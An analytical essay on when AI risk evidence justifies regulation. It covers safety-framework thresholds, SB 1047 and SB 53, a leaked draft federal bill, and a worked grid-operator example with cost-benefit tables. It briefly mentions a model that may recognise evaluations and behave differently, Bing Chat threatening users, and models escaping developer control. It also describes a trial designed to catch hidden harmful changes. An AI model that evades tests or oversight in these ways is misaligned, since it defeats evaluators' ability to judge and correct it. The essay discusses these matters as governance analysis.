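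The evidence still favours Yudkowsky's view of experts' forecasts, since both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress. His own forecasts need checking too. He expected the heads of major AI laboratories to keep dismissing the danger until almost the end, but in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

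### Choosing the threshold beforehand

Fire alarms exist because somebody installed them and decided in advance what people should do when they ring. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing a measurable sign before anyone has a stake in the result, getting the relevant authorities to accept it, agreeing on the response, and publishing how close the measurements are to it. People can write such a rule calmly while the danger is still distant, without looking frightened, and those who later carry it out are only following a procedure.

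AI developers have adopted such thresholds in their safety frameworks, with mixed results. One weakness is vague wording. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has a threshold for models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical weapons. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same test results showed meaningful assistance, and the company would face that disagreement just when it wanted to release the model.

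A developer can also change the rule as the threshold approaches. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such changes may be reasonable. The NIH was right to relax its guidelines as evidence about the danger came in, but a rival's behaviour is not evidence that a model is safe.

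The most serious failure is a test that misses the ability it is meant to detect. A model may recognise the test and behave differently, as may have happened in follow-up tests after the incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. Testers may also lack a technique that users discover a month later. At Reagan National Airport, a threshold based on airliners' collision-avoidance instructions would not have triggered an alarm in the most dangerous place. Setting a very low threshold doesn't fully solve the problem, because people stop responding to repeated false alarms. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so often in a short time that the last alarm barely worried her.

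In the running example, the number that most needs watching is how often operators miss a harmful change that the automatic check has already passed. The regulator writes this rule:

An independent laboratory gives operators 200 harmful changes to review, all of which the automatic check has passed. It does this every three months and before a supplier changes the AI model in its agents or in either check. If the operators approve more than 40, every utility using that combination of models has 72 hours to assign a second engineer to read each agent's changes to protective software without the AI summary. The requirement ends when the combination, or its replacement, passes a trial with new harmful changes.

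If the two checks are independent and operators miss one change in ten, they will approve about 20 of the 200, and almost never more than 40. If the checks share a model and operators miss half, they will approve about 100, so the trial will almost certainly reveal the problem. The rule is less reliable close to the limit, where a combination with a true miss rate of 20% would pass slightly more than half the time.

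The laboratory should mix the harmful changes into ordinary shifts, because operators who know they are in a trial will read more carefully. It should do this on a system that cannot pass the changes to the grid. Some changes should come from the twelve faults utilities have reported, and others from specialists trying to hide them as a capable agent might. The regulator can tighten the limit at once, but to loosen it, the regulator must publish its evidence and wait 90 days, and it cannot apply the looser limit to trials already held.

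The response leaves the agents running, because switching them all off at once might cause a blackout. It also gives the second engineers some practice in work that the agents have taken over. The rule gives little protection against criminals who seize the agents through a shared supplier. Such an attack could bypass operators who had passed every trial, so it needs a separate threshold.

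## Justifying action to those who bear its cost

The regulator in the running example is considering one more safeguard, under which every utility would keep trained staff and a tested plan for restoring power without the AI agents. This would cost the 200 utilities a total of $80 million a year, and the regulator expects it to halve the risk of a multi-day regional blackout. The utilities would pass the cost on to their customers, who can fairly ask why they should pay when none of them has ever lost power in such a blackout caused by an agent.

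In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor put a similar question to governments that want to restrict AI because of a forecast. They question whether a government may legitimately act on such a forecast, even if it happens to be right. This objection is separate from their doubts about scoring forecasts of rare events, which concern accuracy.

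### What a government owes the people it restricts

People have to obey a law whether or not they agree with it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state therefore owes them a justification, and should not restrict their freedom because of a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. People who know the reasons for a law can look for mistakes in them, bring contrary evidence and campaign for repeal. If an official tells a software company only that experts see a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, the company has no reasoning to examine, and it can't wait until 2100 to check the number.

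On this view, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk from AI, but set aside why they might underestimate it. They defend this asymmetry by arguing that advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so have to answer doubts about them.

A policy needs stronger justification when it is costly and the cost falls unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a limit on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and researchers who use these models would bear most of the cost, while any benefit would be spread over everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object when a company uses a forecast to decide what to do with its own product.

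Readers may not be able to tell from a bare number how worried its author is. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which officials then translate back into vague fears.

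People who raise this objection may be making any of three demands:

- no policy without documented harm;
- no costly policy without documented harm;
- no policy that rests on numbers nobody has explained.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't require documented harm before every policy. That requirement would be hard to defend, since it would have blocked the design rules that keep nuclear bombs from going off by accident, which has never happened. They accept estimates of the risk from giant asteroids, although nobody has seen such an impact, because astronomers can explain the estimates. They also want governments to act on AI, through policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They add that a forecast needs less justification when the policy based on it has lower stakes. Their position therefore comes close to combining the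 other two demands, with a good explanation accepted in place of documented harm.

One reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and a policy should also be good enough if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair correction, because a policy chosen for being harmless when the risk is negligible could be far too weak if the true risk is 3%. A government that wants a policy to fit a range of estimates therefore has to check it against both the lowest and the highest.

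### A veto in California

California's SB 1047 became the first big test of these demands in law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and to have a way to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

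Some opponents came close to demanding documented harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or helping to create weapons. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for different reasons. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their abilities. Such an analysis provides evidence of where a technology is heading, which can justify a rule before anyone has been hurt.

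Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A large model that did something trivial would have faced strict standards, while a small specialised model might be more dangerous and escape them. This objection concerns which systems to cover and doesn't establish how much evidence a government needs. Newsom also didn't specify what the analysis would have to show before he would sign a bill.

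Critics found Newsom's veto message inconsistent. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that the bill would mainly have required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, and that Newsom himself called for safety protocols in the message. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, complained in a California State Senate press release that Newsom thought the bill went both too far and not far enough. Wiener also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

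The newsletter Transformer proposed if-then commitments as a compromise between the two sides, similar to the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. Companies only have to plan their protections and keep testing until a test finds a dangerous ability, such as advising an amateur on making a biological weapon. SB 1047 would have required such plans but let companies decide most of their content. The compromise meets the demand for evidence without waiting for a disaster, but it depends on tests that can detect the ability in time.

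### Rules that produce evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while governments that wait may leave people unprotected. The experts found that AI was already causing harm through scams, fake sexual images, bias and breaches of privacy, but they had only partial evidence about AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. A government that acted only on documented harm would therefore have addressed the fake images and ignored loss of control, even if loss of control was the larger danger.

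Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Narayanan and fourteen other researchers offered one response in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which argued for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, meaning those that are hard to reverse. It also called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines, and for a blueprint that matches possible developments to policy responses. Supporters of this approach have since also asked governments to speed up the gathering of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, monitoring harm afterwards and legally protecting outside researchers.

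Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are easy to measure get more study than subtle or slow ones, and dangers without precedent leave no data. Companies also choose what to disclose. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of how its decisions had led to it.

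Companies may have a reason not to record a danger. A legal guide that Casper and colleagues quote warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may be creating evidence for a future opponent in court. Without a duty to document risks, a company that looks for dangers may have greater legal exposure than one that never looked.

Their solution depends on distinguishing *substantive* rules, which limit what a company may do (such as a ban on a food ingredient), from *process* rules, which govern how the company goes about it (such as a requirement to print nutrition facts). Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these supply the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, none of which requires assuming that a particular danger is real.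 Several would supply evidence that assessors of catastrophic risk lack.

| Measure | What an assessor could learn |
|---|---|
| Developers report incidents | How often systems fail, and how often they nearly do if the law covers near misses |
| Developers monitor how people use their systems | The exposure needed to turn a count into a rate |
| Independent specialists assess the risk | Whether outsiders find paths to harm that the developer missed |
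| Developers document how they would shut a system down | Whether a safeguard in the event tree exists |
| The law protects whistleblowers | Whether engineers think the risk is higher than managers do |

Some object that these duties are too burdensome, but Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Others fear that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

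Both replies are sound, but the paper is too quick to call the cost of process rules negligible. Some of the most useful evidence is commercially sensitive, as METR found when Anthropic removed much of it from a published review. A company required to publish a safety plan can comply with one too vague to test. Process rules also can't stop the release of a dangerous model. They are a good first step if tests or near misses give some sign of the danger, but a weak defence otherwise.

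The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want more testing, disclosure and monitoring, and both accept that a lack of evidence can count against a strict rule. They mainly disagree about how much to trust someone who asks for more evidence before acting.

### Testing the tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues distrust such requests because other industries have misused them. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies promoted doubtful research and insisted that the science was too unsettled to act on. To show the resemblance, Casper and colleagues quote three calls for caution without attribution and ask readers to guess where each came from. One is from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from the Lofgren letter about SB 1047, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

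The three are hard to tell apart, but their similarity is weak evidence of bad faith, because an honest sceptic and a paid one would both ask for more data. The tobacco and climate examples also come from disputes in which the sceptics were wrong, and in other disputes they have been right. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Manufacturers protested that the evidence was too weak. Congress suspended the ban, required a warning label and asked for more research. Scientists later found that the tumours arose through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people, so the manufacturers were right despite their obvious interest in the outcome. Congress dropped the label in 2000. It had also responded much as Casper and colleagues would advise, by adopting a process rule while researchers investigated.

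An important weakness in the comparison with tobacco is that the tobacco companies were denying documented harm. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reported that men who smoked were about ten times as likely to get lung cancer as men who did not. A sceptic about extinction by AI is right that no such harm has been documented. Climate change is a closer match. In 1990 scientists could not yet clearly detect human influence on the climate, and waiting until they could meant letting more carbon dioxide build up. But their forecasts rested on well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave.

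Hiscott (2025) adds in *Smokescreen* that tobacco executives did not warn people about cigarettes, while some leaders of AI companies publicise the dangers of their own products. She mentions a cynical explanation, that these leaders want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem. Whatever their motives, an assessor can't assume that everyone in the industry always plays the danger down.

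The comparison between AI developers and tobacco companies is strongest on who controls the evidence. Tobacco companies knew more about their products than the public did, and AI developers do too. Hiscott cites a 2020 study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few leading universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article, including Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs, had company ties that it did not disclose. A general note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations.

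Readers should know about such ties, but they don't make an argument wrong. A better test of sincerity is whether people who ask for more evidence will say what result would change their minds, and will support the rules needed to obtain it. Li soon had a chance to do at least one of these.

### From SB 53 to a test of imminence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he was working with Li and other specialists on a science-based analysis of where the most advanced models were heading, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, treats modelling, simulation and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave as evidence, alongside observed harm. It argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The report recommends more disclosure,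 incident reporting, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, and cites the tobacco and energy industries as examples of what happens when companies keep what they know to themselves.

California turned much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law mostly regulates process. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but gives the state no power to approve or block a model. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Casper and colleagues surveyed national policies in February 2025 and found only one of their 15 measures, a government AI institute, fully in place in the United States. Within a year California had made several of the others binding, following advice from a group co-led by someone whose call for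 evidence Casper and colleagues had criticised.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and the harm would exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. This definition mostly determines which dangers a company has to consider and describe. If one of them turns out not to be real, the company will have done some unnecessary analysis, so a fairly low standard of evidence is appropriate.

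In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that used the same figures for a different purpose. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would examine the models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result.

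The draft resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's principle in that an official who wanted to stop a model would have to give reasons in public, and the developer could challenge them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft on similar grounds. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces.

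According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft would require the judge to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized the draft for not telling the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The judge would also owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, although they might be the only people outside the company who had examined the model.

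Mowshowitz thinks the workplace comparison counts against the draft. Under workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. A mistake about an advanced model might also be impossible to undo, while a mistake about one factory is limited in scale. He agrees that governments can abuse such a power, and he criticises an improvised federal action against Anthropic's Fable 5 model. He would let officials block a model first, under a formal procedure, and let the company contest the order quickly afterwards.

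"Imminent" is the most demanding word in the draft. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per utility-year, the fleet in the running example has a 2% chance of a blackout each year and an expected loss of $1 billion. A judge could find that risk foreseeable but hardly imminent, and might well reach the same conclusion every year until a blackout happened. The standard makes some sense for a complete shutdown, which would be expensive and might itself cause a blackout. But Hashim notes that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would therefore provide for evaluation, disclosure and court orders, but no way to require moderate precautions when the evidence is moderate.

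The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Much of the FRONTIER Act, which representatives from both parties introduced in July 2026, would do the same, but that bill sets standards for evaluators and makes it easier to block a model. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, and Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

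### The $80 million safeguard

The regulator wants to require a moderate precaution, and it has no documented blackout to justify one. It can still compare the cost with the expected benefit:

yearly saving = 200 utilities × blackouts per utility-year × $50 billion × ½

The safeguard halves the risk, so it saves half the expected loss. It breaks even when the rate is 1.6 in 100,000 per utility-year, because the saving then equals the $80 million cost.

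| Blackouts per utility-year | Basis for the figure | Yearly saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Event tree for unauthorised changes, with independent checks | $50 million | −$30 million |
| 1.6 in 100,000 | Break-even | $80 million | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Event tree with checks that share a model, corrected for possible omissions | $500 million | $420 million |
| 2.2 in 10,000 | Twelve precursors | $1.1 billion | $1.02 billion |

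Engineers who base their estimate on the precursors and those who use the corrected tree disagree about the risk by a factor of more than two, but the comparison shows that both should support the safeguard. They don't need to agree on a single probability, only on whether the rate is above or below 1.6 in 100,000, which is one blackout in about 300 years across the whole fleet.

A utility that opposes the safeguard because of its cost therefore also has to defend a number. The lowest figure in the table would support the utility's case, but it covers only one path to a blackout and is valid only if the two checks fail independently and the tree leaves nothing out. Adding the regulator's allowance for omissions raises the figure to about 6 in 100,000, well above break-even. The regulator still bears the burden of proof, but can meet it by publishing the twelve precursors and how engineers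 scored them, so that anyone can check whether a score is too high.

Waiting for documented harm would be expensive. At 1 in 10,000, the fleet can expect one blackout in 50 years. The expected loss over that time is $50 billion without the safeguard, compared with $25 billion plus the safeguard's $4 billion cost if it is installed.

Some disagreements remain, such as whether the safeguard would halve the risk. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would still be worth its cost if it cut the risk by only 8%, but at 1 in 100,000 it would have to cut the risk by 80%. The regulator can better estimate the reduction by holding drills in which staff try to restore a simulated grid without the agents.

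People may also dispute which risk to count. If human programmers would have introduced half of the faults anyway, the agents' marginal risk is only half of the total. That matters when deciding whether to ban the agents, but it doesn't weaken the case for the safeguard, because a tested restoration plan also works after a human mistake. The plan would also help after a storm, a benefit that the table leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of policy, since some of its value doesn't depend on any estimate of the risk from AI.

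The calculation can't determine who should pay. A small rural utility might struggle to pay the average cost of $400,000 a year per utility, which a large company would hardly notice. Its customers could accept every number in the table and still object to paying an equal share if a blackout would mostly hurt a distant city. The regulator could charge utilities according to their size, or make the agents' suppliers contribute, but it would have to defend that choice as fair.

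Experience will not soon show that the decision was right, either. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per utility-year, the chance of getting through the next ten years without a blackout is about 82% even without the safeguard, so customers will probably see $800 million spent to prevent a disaster that never came. The fleet would need almost 190,000 utility-years without a blackout, or more than 900 years of operation, to show from its record alone that the rate is below break-even. If the regulator wants to promise to end the requirement when it is no longer needed, it has to base that promise on trials and precursors.

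The same method works much less well for human extinction. American agencies value a life saved at more than $10 million, which puts the loss of eight billion people at around $80 quadrillion. A policy that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by a tenth would break even at a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Both groups' median forecasts in the 2022 tournament, 0.38% and 3%, are far above that, so the gap between them would not affect the decision. But almost any drastic policy would pass this test. If the calculation also counts everyone who might ever be born, even a minute probability would be enough to justify the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

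The calculation also assumes that the policy would reduce the risk. Another reader of their essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. A policy that raised the risk of extinction by a tenth would do as much harm as the imagined policy would do good, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to raise that risk. The regulator can hold a drill to see whether its plan restores the power, but nobody can test a halt to AI development that way. A government that wanted a halt would therefore have to explain, step by step, how it would make extinction less likely, and let its opponents dispute each step.
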